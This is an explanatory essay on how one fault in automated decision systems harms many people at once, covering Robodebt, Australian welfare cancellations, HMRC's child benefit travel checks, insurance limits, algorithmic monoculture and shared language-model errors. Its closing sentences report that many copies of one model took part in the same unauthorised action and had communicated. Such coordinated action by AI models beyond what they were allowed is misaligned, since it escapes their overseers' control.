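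A program's errors are also easier to repair. Engineers can correct one line of code and change every future decision, whereas an office would have to retrain 100 officials and check that they had all understood. If the office has kept its records, it can also run the corrected program on past cases and list everyone whose result changes, which nobody can do for mistakes made by tired officials.

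All this depends on someone recognising the error. One common check, the "noise audit" that Kahneman recommends to organisations, cannot help with that. Several employees judge the same realistic case separately, and the organisation measures how much they disagree. A program with a reversed objective would pass, because it would give the same answer each time. To find a shared error, the organisation has to compare some decisions with a standard from outside the system. A small sample may be enough if the fault is common, but only if the reviewers can tell a wrong decision from a right one.

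Whether repetition is helpful or dangerous therefore depends on how long the error takes to discover. Facebook's engineers saw a surge in misinformation almost as soon as it began but took about five months to fix the cause. The reversed political scale stayed in print for about five years, although correcting it required only a change of sign.

### When the number of errors overwhelms the remedy

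The thousandth error often does more harm than the first, because the people who correct errors can handle only so many at a time. The argument that only the average matters relies on the opposite assumption.

Suppose an appeals office can correct 150 decisions a year. If errors are independent, the 10,000 cases will produce about 100 mistakes and almost never more than 150, so the office can correct them all within the year. If a fault in the program affects 1,090 cases, the last person waits more than seven years for a correction. If all 10,000 decisions are wrong, the last person waits 67 years.

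The average number of errors is 100 in all three examples, but the number expected to remain uncorrected after a year differs. It is practically zero when errors are independent, 86 with a 1-in-11 chance of 1,090 errors, and 98.5 with a 1-in-100 chance of 10,000. When the errors are correlated, the appeals office can correct very few of them in time.

A real agency could hire more staff or reverse all the affected decisions at once, which would be much faster than hearing each appeal. It can do so only once it accepts that the cases have a common cause. Until then, appeals staff may treat each complaint as a separate dispute, as happened in some of the benefit cases that official inquiries later examined. Delay also harms some people more than others. Someone who loses a month's income may fall behind on rent and lose their home, and a correct payment years later does not restore it.

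### Losses that insurers cannot pool

Compensation is also harder to fund when one fault causes many losses at once. Insurers collect a small premium from each of many customers and pay the few who suffer a loss. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $1 million, and $13 million will cover almost every year. If a single fault hits all the companies together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

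Adding customers solves this only when losses are independent. As the pool grows, the standard deviation of the share of customers with a loss approaches

√(p(1 − p)c)

If p is 1% and c is 0, this is zero, so a large enough insurer can predict its costs almost exactly. If c is 0.1, it never falls below about 3.1 percentage points, or about three times the average loss rate, however many customers join.

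Investors face the same limit when they spread money over many shares. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a simulation in which the finance professor Andrew Lo and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios with different facts about a company's shares. The more capable models changed their valuations less when the facts changed. In portfolios based on the models' output, adding more shares reduced volatility, but only to a floor well above the theoretical minimum. Klement notes that AI does not yet drive a major part of real trading.

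Insurers and brokers now raise the same concern about AI. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which draws on the Financial Times. He said it could not absorb a supplier's failure that caused a thousand losses at once, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* gives his figure as 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

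The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, also expects losses from generative AI to be more correlated than traditional losses and to spread quickly between customers. It adds that the uses of AI differ so much that insurers struggle to form pools of similar risks. Both problems could make AI harder to insure, because insurers prefer many similar customers whose losses have separate causes. The association considers older, narrower AI systems relatively insurable because their risks are easier to predict. That may be true of their everyday errors, but a narrow scoring program can also have a reversed scale that affects every case.

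Much of the concern is about companies that depend on the same supplier or on similar models. Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) warns about reliance on a few cloud and AI providers. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports on a University of St. Gallen study for the insurer Zurich, which warns that spreading risk across several AI providers and models gives companies a false sense of security, because different models often have similar data and designs. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it records what people in the industry fear and does not measure how correlated losses are.

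In *AI Risk*, the insurer Allianz describes the number of clearly confirmed AI losses as limited, although it suspects that AI plays a part in many others where nobody can prove it. Allianz also warns that even a small error rate can cause many incidents when companies use a system on a large scale. This warning concerns the average number of errors, not whether they are correlated. If a system makes unrelated errors in 0.1% of ten million transactions, an insurer can expect about 10,000 errors and charge accordingly. It would have far more trouble covering a 0.1% chance that all ten million go wrong, even though the average is the same.

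Some insurers already cover the more predictable kind. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* reports that Munich Re and Greenlight Re now insure losses from errors by AI screening tools. According to Tom's Hardware, Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excludes events that could cause "widespread" incidents. This exclusion fits the formula closely, since it leaves the insurer with losses it can pool.

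Other insurers want broader exclusions. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude claims linked to AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Since January 2026, standard forms have let American insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick reports that, besides correlation, insurers cite the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of modelling losses. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

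Those who give these warnings often have something to sell. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that do not mention it. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies. We can tell from these insurers' and brokers' statements that they take correlated losses seriously, but not how large the correlation is, because none of them gives a figure for c.

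Insurance exclusions also affect people who have never bought a policy. A company without cover can usually compensate one customer out of its own funds. If the same fault harms ten thousand customers, their claims arrive together, and the company may run out of money before paying them all.

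## Official inquiries into single faults that harmed thousands

Governments decide millions of benefit claims, usually under one set of rules, so a single fault can affect everyone whose case it applies to. If it harms enough people, ministers or a parliament may order an inquiry with access to records that a company would normally keep private. The royal commission on Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, received more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

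Investigators with this access can usually establish how a fault worked, when officials learned of it and who was responsible. Like the known reversals, the faults they examine do not show how often such systems fail. Investigators also rarely test whether officials would have made fewer mistakes deciding the same cases without the system.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australians on income support report their earnings, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. Robodebt began in 2015 as an attempt to find people who had been overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year because they under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with tax records.

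A tax record gives a person's total earnings for the year, but their benefit depends on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme therefore divided the annual total evenly across the year, a method called income averaging. As ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains, the department then based debts on the difference between these averaged earnings and what people had reported while on benefits.

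Suppose an unemployment benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above A$100 (these rates are invented). A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the second half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (in work) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefits) |
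|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | none claimed | A$150 |

Her annual earnings of A$26,000, divided by 26, come to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she should have received only A$150 a fortnight in the second half of the year, so she appears to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. She actually owes nothing, and the debt appears only because averaging moved half her wages from fortnights when she received no benefit into fortnights when she did.

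If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. A better-paid job would have made the false debt larger, and at A$2,600 a fortnight or more, the method would have claimed back all A$7,800 she received. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

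An official who checked the woman's debt by repeating the division would have got the same answer. To detect the fault, the official would have needed her payslips, or at least the dates of her job, and she might have had to find these herself several years later.

According to *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* in Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of roughly A$4,000 each.

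Robodebt had already drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking and insurance regulator. In 2017, Professor Whiteford, a social policy researcher who later analysed the scheme for the royal commission, warned about income averaging. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone.

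Some people won their appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme was still running. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, just as an override corrects only one case.

The royal commission, under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that the department's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It made 57 recommendations,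 including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

The commission also found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, a finding quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). That is plausible, since an official who spoke to the woman in the example could have learned that she had lost her job mid-year. But an official told to apply the averaging formula would have produced the same false debt. Staff would have helped only if they had the time to ask for payslips and the authority to use them.

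The government settled a class action in November 2020. It agreed to repay A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. In September 2024, after the royal commission's findings, the victims' lawyers appealed against the settlement and added new claims. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports that the deal, which needed the Federal Court's approval, also allowed up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

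About 450,000 people joined the class action, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. An equal split of the new settlement would give each of them about A$1,060, but only those who registered can receive a payment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the deadline for late registrations as 15 May 2026, almost eleven years after the scheme began.

### A changed law and an unchanged program

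In Australia, unemployed people on income support have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for those who don't. People collect demerits for missed tasks, and those who keep missing them can lose one week's payment, then two weeks' and finally the whole payment. Anyone who loses the whole payment has to wait four weeks and apply again.

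The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework's policy and computer system, while staff at Services Australia decide on penalties. Before a cancellation, an official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse for missing the task. If not, the official recorded a failure, and the computer system immediately cancelled the payment.

This was lawful until April 2022, because the law said that the government "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who had rejected someone's excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was suitable. It might not be, for example, if the person missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

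Nobody changed the program, and officials did not start making the second decision the law required, which was whether to cancel the payment or choose a milder response. The Ombudsman found that the system constrained them, because it gave them no chance to make that choice after they recorded a failure. Every cancellation therefore involved a person, but that person decided only whether to record the failure.

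The agencies had several chances to notice the problem. DEWR's policy staff wanted the amendment to support existing practice and expected no change in procedure. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automated system worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies discussed the draft four days later, and DEWR recorded that they had found no effects on Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

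DEWR later tested whether its software followed its business rules, the department's own account of how the software should behave. The Ombudsman could not establish that these tests also compared the software with the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had legal support, but both agencies believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so the checks were unlikely to identify it as unlawful.

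DEWR learned of the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, when outside lawyers mentioned it while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped them when it first heard of the risk, but considered that the draft advice gave the department enough reason to stop them immediately.

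This chronology shows what an inquiry can add to an agency's own account. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) dates the discovery to July 2024, when it "became clear" that the cancellations might not be valid, and describes the decision to stop them as immediate. The statement doesn't mention the lawyers' warning ten months earlier or the draft advice in March.

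The fault led to 985 unlawful decisions, which cancelled the payments of 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the case, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), adds that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

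People other than the 964 were also wrongly penalised under the framework. DEWR found three software defects that affected another 1,326 people, mostly by keeping them too long in the stage where penalties apply. The largest had been in the system since 2018. DEWR's IT staff found it in April 2020 but misdiagnosed it, and the department did not fix it until August 2023. That repair accidentally created the second defect, which affected 73 people.

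The system also cancels payments when someone whose payment is on hold does not complete a required task within four weeks, and these cancellations may have affected far more people. For these cancellations, the Ombudsman cites a Guardian analysis estimating that more than 300,000 people lost payments illegally. The Ombudsman's two reports did not investigate that figure.

By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80. This is about A$1,445 each, close to four weeks of income support. The compensation therefore appears to cover the lost payments but little or nothing for consequences such as missed rent. The Ombudsman judged this approach unfair, partly because anyone who wanted more had to find old records to prove a loss that the government had caused.

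The inquiry showed that every decision skipped a required step, but nobody knows how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if officials had followed the new law. Some had missed tasks repeatedly, and an official might have considered their circumstances and cancelled the payment anyway.

The 2022 law also required the head of DEWR to issue rules for treating users of digital employment services fairly, including on bias, privacy and transparency. DEWR drafted the rules but postponed them after the Robodebt commission reported, so that they would match a wider government reform of automated decisions that Robodebt had prompted. By August 2025 there were still no such rules for the system, which had been cancelling payments unlawfully.

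Repairing the framework has taken much longer than stopping it. In June 2025, a review by the consultancy Deloitte concluded that nobody could give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. A year later, Shepparton News reported that DEWR's head, Simon Duggan, had told senators the department needed to make substantial changes to its software, procedures and staff training. DEWR resumed two parts of the framework on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for not completing a required task within four weeks. It expects to resume the rest in early 2027.

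A program can also become wrong without a change in the law. At Publicjobs, Ireland's public-service recruitment body, outdated scoring of two questions gave 12,656 candidates wrong results in 2026. Another Australian system, a tool for assessing older people's care needs, gives staff even less control than they had over the cancellations. Assessors may not override its result. An Ombudsman's report on the tool in October 2026 did not measure its clinical accuracy, so it cannot show how often assessors would be right to disagree.

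### Child benefit and unused plane tickets

In Britain, officials themselves decided to stop people's payments, but they relied on a list of names from a computer match. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. After the first claim, HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16.

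To find people who had left, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline records and returned the details of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Most of these records come from information airlines collect before a flight, so they include passengers who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family had booked a flight but did not leave because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry appeared to still be abroad.

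HMRC knew about these weaknesses, so its 2024 pilot included a second check, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Before stopping anyone's payments, experienced staff looked in the tax system for signs that the person still had a job in the UK. This check removed about one in eight matches.

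When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved this employment check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. In a written answer to Parliament, a minister said HMRC wanted to streamline the process (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). HMRC told the National Audit Office that the main reason was staffing. The experienced officials it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operations, analysis and policy staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

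HMRC also changed the letter it sent to people who had travelled to most European countries. It grew to 14 pages, with more than 70 questions, and HMRC did not test it first. In its assessment before the expansion, HMRC had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for families entitled to the money.

A third change was accidental. In the pilot, the Home Office had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but this time it looked back over five years. It matched about the same proportion of claimants as before, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the expansion had begun. As with the reversed scholarship list, the total looked normal although the cases behind it had changed. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would stop payments for a child who was born after the parent's supposed absence.

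HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 families between August and October. It told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making, because staff made each decision using guidance. But HMRC had already postponed the check that could have contradicted the travel records, so staff who saw only a match with those records had little basis for rejecting it.

Families in Northern Ireland were especially likely to lose payments by mistake. Many people there fly out of the UK and return by land through the Republic of Ireland, so no airline records their arrival back in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 of these families and found 744 (90%) eligible.

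The first clear sign of trouble came in early October, when phone calls began to rise as a proportion of open cases, although complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase. HMRC realised around the middle of the month that it needed to act, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week, and it stopped opening them only at the end of the month. By then it had started to bring back a simpler version of the employment check, which it trained the new staff to carry out.

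This check restored 5,327 families' payments by the middle of November. If HMRC had kept it at the start, most of those families would probably have lost nothing. But it would not have helped about 9,000 other eligible families, some of whom may have been self-employed and so missing from the records HMRC checked. The same problem had already appeared in the pilot, which stopped payments to 3,656 families, about 1,400 of whom were eligible. HMRC treated the pilot as a success because it found a higher share of ineligible claims than HMRC's other checks, and because HMRC expected to save £14 for every £1 spent.

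### How many families were entitled

Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gives the latest figures in a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee. About 14,400 families were eligible and 9,300 were not, with 100 cases still open on 27 July 2026. Early press reports had put the number of families who got their payments back higher, at about 17,000.

| Date | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
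|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

The higher number comes from HMRC's January count. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that HMRC had then found just under 5% of the families ineligible and still had 5,600 cases open. HMRC corrected its figures in March after further checks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected table shows only 12,800 families confirmed as eligible at the end of December, so some of the 17,000 restored payments must have gone to families whose claims HMRC had not confirmed by then.

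The table also shows that an early count can mislead. In December, 92% of closed cases had ended in the family's favour, which made the travel data look almost useless. Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, and HMRC made replying easier by accepting confirmation over the telephone. Most of the ineligible cases closed in January and February, many because nobody had answered.

Even the July figures are not an exact count of who was living in the UK. HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply, and some of them may have been eligible but ill, confused by the form or unaware of the letter. The number of families counted as ineligible has fallen by about 300 since February as people asked HMRC to reconsider. The National Audit Office also thinks that telephone confirmation made the check easier to pass, so some ineligible families may have been counted as eligible.

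The National Audit Office tried to compare the expansion with the pilot, in which experienced staff had checked employment first. HMRC found that 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the expansion. The difference doesn't measure how much better the experienced staff were, because HMRC had also changed the period it searched and the evidence it accepted. To find out, HMRC would have had to give similar cases to both groups at the same time, under the same rules.

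HMRC apologised and backdated the payments of families it found eligible. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63. It cited the low level of complaints and compensation as evidence about families' experience, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, families had waited for their money. Families had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, so those who borrowed money and waited may not have applied. HMRC estimates that the expansion saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected to save in the first year.

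When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it put the employment check back at the beginning, added ferry and rail records, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic. It also gave families at least a month to reply before stopping payments. This reply period protects eligible families even when the travel data are wrong, as long as they receive the letter and can answer it.

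HMRC began with only 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked all of them. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, up from 39% in the first expansion. The final share may be even higher if, as before, cases in which families do not reply are closed last.

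## When many institutions rely on the same algorithm

A family that wrongly lost its Child Benefit had only HMRC to turn to. A job applicant whom one company rejects can usually try another, which may recognise what the first one missed. That safeguard fails if both companies use the same software, because the software repeats its mistake. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

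Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region that grows only one crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to similar systems that share parts, such as training data. They report that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100 list of the largest American companies, relied on one supplier of hiring tools, Hirevue. A supplier may adapt its software to each customer, so two companies that use Hirevue may not get the same ranking of applicants.

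### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even while the algorithm is working normally. The comparison with crops leaves this out, since it suggests that monoculture does harm only when something goes wrong, such as a new disease or a software fault.

In their model, two firms each have one job to fill from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas their staff make mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked applicant still available.

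Suppose, with invented numbers, that three applicants would be worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's staff rank them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order 20% of the time. The algorithm reverses the order 12% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 5.48 | 5.21 |
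| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 5.40 on average, less than the 5.48 it would get if both relied on their own staff. The best applicant goes without a job 12% of the time when the firms share the algorithm, compared with 4% when they use separate staff, because both firms would then have to reverse the order.

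Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of accuracy among the staff, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either ranking is still better, on average, than the person in second place on it. In the example, when the two firms' staff disagree, one has put the applicant worth 10 first and the other the applicant worth 0. Their average is 5, and the applicant in second place is always worth 2. When this condition holds, a hiring committee that has filled one job and has another to fill does better, on average, by meeting again the next day and ranking the remaining candidates afresh than by taking the second name on its old list.

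The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better, on average, if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to have passed over a good applicant. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow every driver's journey.

The loss in the example is small and occurs only when the algorithm reverses the order between about 10.4% and 14.3% of the time. Below that range, both firms would gain by sharing the algorithm. Above it, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its own staff. Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom also wrote the 2021 paper, describe the gap in that paper as modest. They cite later work showing that when firms can choose freely among shared and private ways of ranking, their choices lead to at least half of the best total value they could have achieved.

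### The moral argument about exclusion

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the harm to firms, while Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, are concerned with the applicants. They begin with a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. This rule is arbitrary, meaning that it does not serve even the employer's own interests. But Creel and Hellman argue that a rejected applicant normally has no right to a sensible decision from a particular employer, so the manager's foolish rule wrongs no one.

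A thousand managers who each follow their own odd rules will turn away different people. If one system replaces them all, its mixture of good, biased and arbitrary rules will apply everywhere, and the people it misjudges will lose opportunities across a whole industry. Creel and Hellman consider this systemic exclusion a moral wrong because it closes off so much of a person's life. A harm of that size needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't even have the benefit of picking out good workers.

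In their view, the usual tests of fairness between groups do not solve this problem. An algorithm could accept the same share of men and women, or have the same error rate for both, and still misjudge the same individuals every time. They therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, and do not demand that every rule be rational.

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about "bottlenecks", a term from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. They imagine a society in which one test at the age of sixteen determines who becomes a warrior, and warriors get all the best food, housing and pay. Even if every child had the same training, those without a talent for fighting could not succeed, and any flaw in the test would affect everybody. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects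 and the more strictly it controls them. Jain and colleagues want several kinds of assessment as well as several kinds of opportunity, even where a single test would be well justified.

### Measuring how often every system fails the same person

Bommasani and colleagues use "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed independently:

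ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three will fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of them. If researchers find that all three fail 4%, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 40. A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. In this example the ratio is at most 100, when all three systems fail the same 10% of people.

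The highest possible ratio depends on how accurate the systems are. If three systems each fail 40% of people, the ratio can't exceed 6.25, even when all three fail the same 40%. If each fails 1%, it can reach 10,000. A high ratio can therefore occur when very few people are affected, so it needs to be read alongside the percentage of people whom every system fails.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with more parts in common to have higher ratios. They first tested shared training data by comparing models trained on records of the same people with models trained on separate samples of the same population. With American census records, for example, three models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. In most tests, the models with shared data failed the same people more often. In an experiment with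 German credit records, the error rates were nearly identical with and without sharing, so a company that checked only accuracy would have seen little difference.

The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained programs to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a large model already trained on images and text from the web, and others were trained from scratch. The programs trained from scratch had the highest ratios, even though they shared no starting model, which was the opposite of the prediction. The researchers suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the programs built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

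As predicted, the ratio in tests with text was highest when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a final step for each task. But adjusting less than 0.1% of the shared model's parameters gave about the same ratio as adjusting all of them, so the number of shared parameters does not explain the results either.

The census experiment also supports Creel and Hellman's point about groups. The ratio was close to 1 for racial groups but clearly higher for individuals, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed these joint failures. However, the models in these experiments made different predictions about each person, and none of the tests had several employers judging the same applicants for similar jobs.

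### Failures shared by commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial tools from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. They used records of how the tools had performed on eleven collections of text, images and speech, with three competing tools for each collection. In all eleven, the three tools failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table covers four of the collections, and its last three columns are calculated from the failure rates in the paper.

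| Collection and task | Failure rates of the three tools | All three fail | Expected if independent | Ratio | Share of the best tool's failures that the other two also fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 | 53% |
| SHOP (positive or negative text) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 | 50% |
| RAFDB (facial expressions) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4 | 54% |
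| IMDB (positive or negative text) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 | 32% |

The ratios range from 3 to about 260, mostly because the tools differ so much in accuracy. The last column varies far less. In three of the four collections, when the best tool failed, both competitors also failed about half the time. The exception is IMDB, where the least accurate tool was wrong almost as often as a coin toss would be.

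Improving one tool did little to reduce the number of cases that every tool got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's tool became 2.5% more accurate on a collection of reviews called WAIMAI. It got 78 reviews right that all three tools had previously got wrong, but it also began to misjudge 78 others that both competitors already got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three got wrong did not change. Across all the improvements in the study, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a tool could have corrected but only about 10% of those it did correct.

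The tools may fail together because these cases are hard. In one collection of face pictures, each labelled by ten people, the tools failed together more often on pictures that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly everyone had labelled the same way. Toups and colleagues calculate that difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of cases were around three and a half times as hard as average. Shared training data or methods are another possible cause, but outsiders could not check this because the companies keep the details of their systems secret. A company can see the joint failures only if it tests its competitors' tools on the same cases.

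People also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-cancer programs with two dermatologists on 656 photographs, and the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the programs'. Two of each is too few to conclude much about doctors in general. On the darkest skin, both programs failed together 8.2% more often than they would if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5% less often. The dermatologists, by contrast, showed no significant difference between skin tones.

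### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

A company that wants a second opinion can now choose from hundreds of language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how different these models are by comparing the answers of 71 of them to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, Stanford University's public comparison of models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On another public comparison, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

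Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70% of mistaken choices and the others 15% each, two unconnected people who are both wrong will agree 53.5% of the time. The questions may therefore explain some of the agreement, but they can hardly explain why certain pairs agree so much more than others. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

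Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Companies that each pick the best model available may therefore unintentionally make similar mistakes.

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer work supports the same conclusion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many copies of one model had taken part in the same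 unauthorised action. The copies had also communicated, so their similarity may be only part of the explanation.

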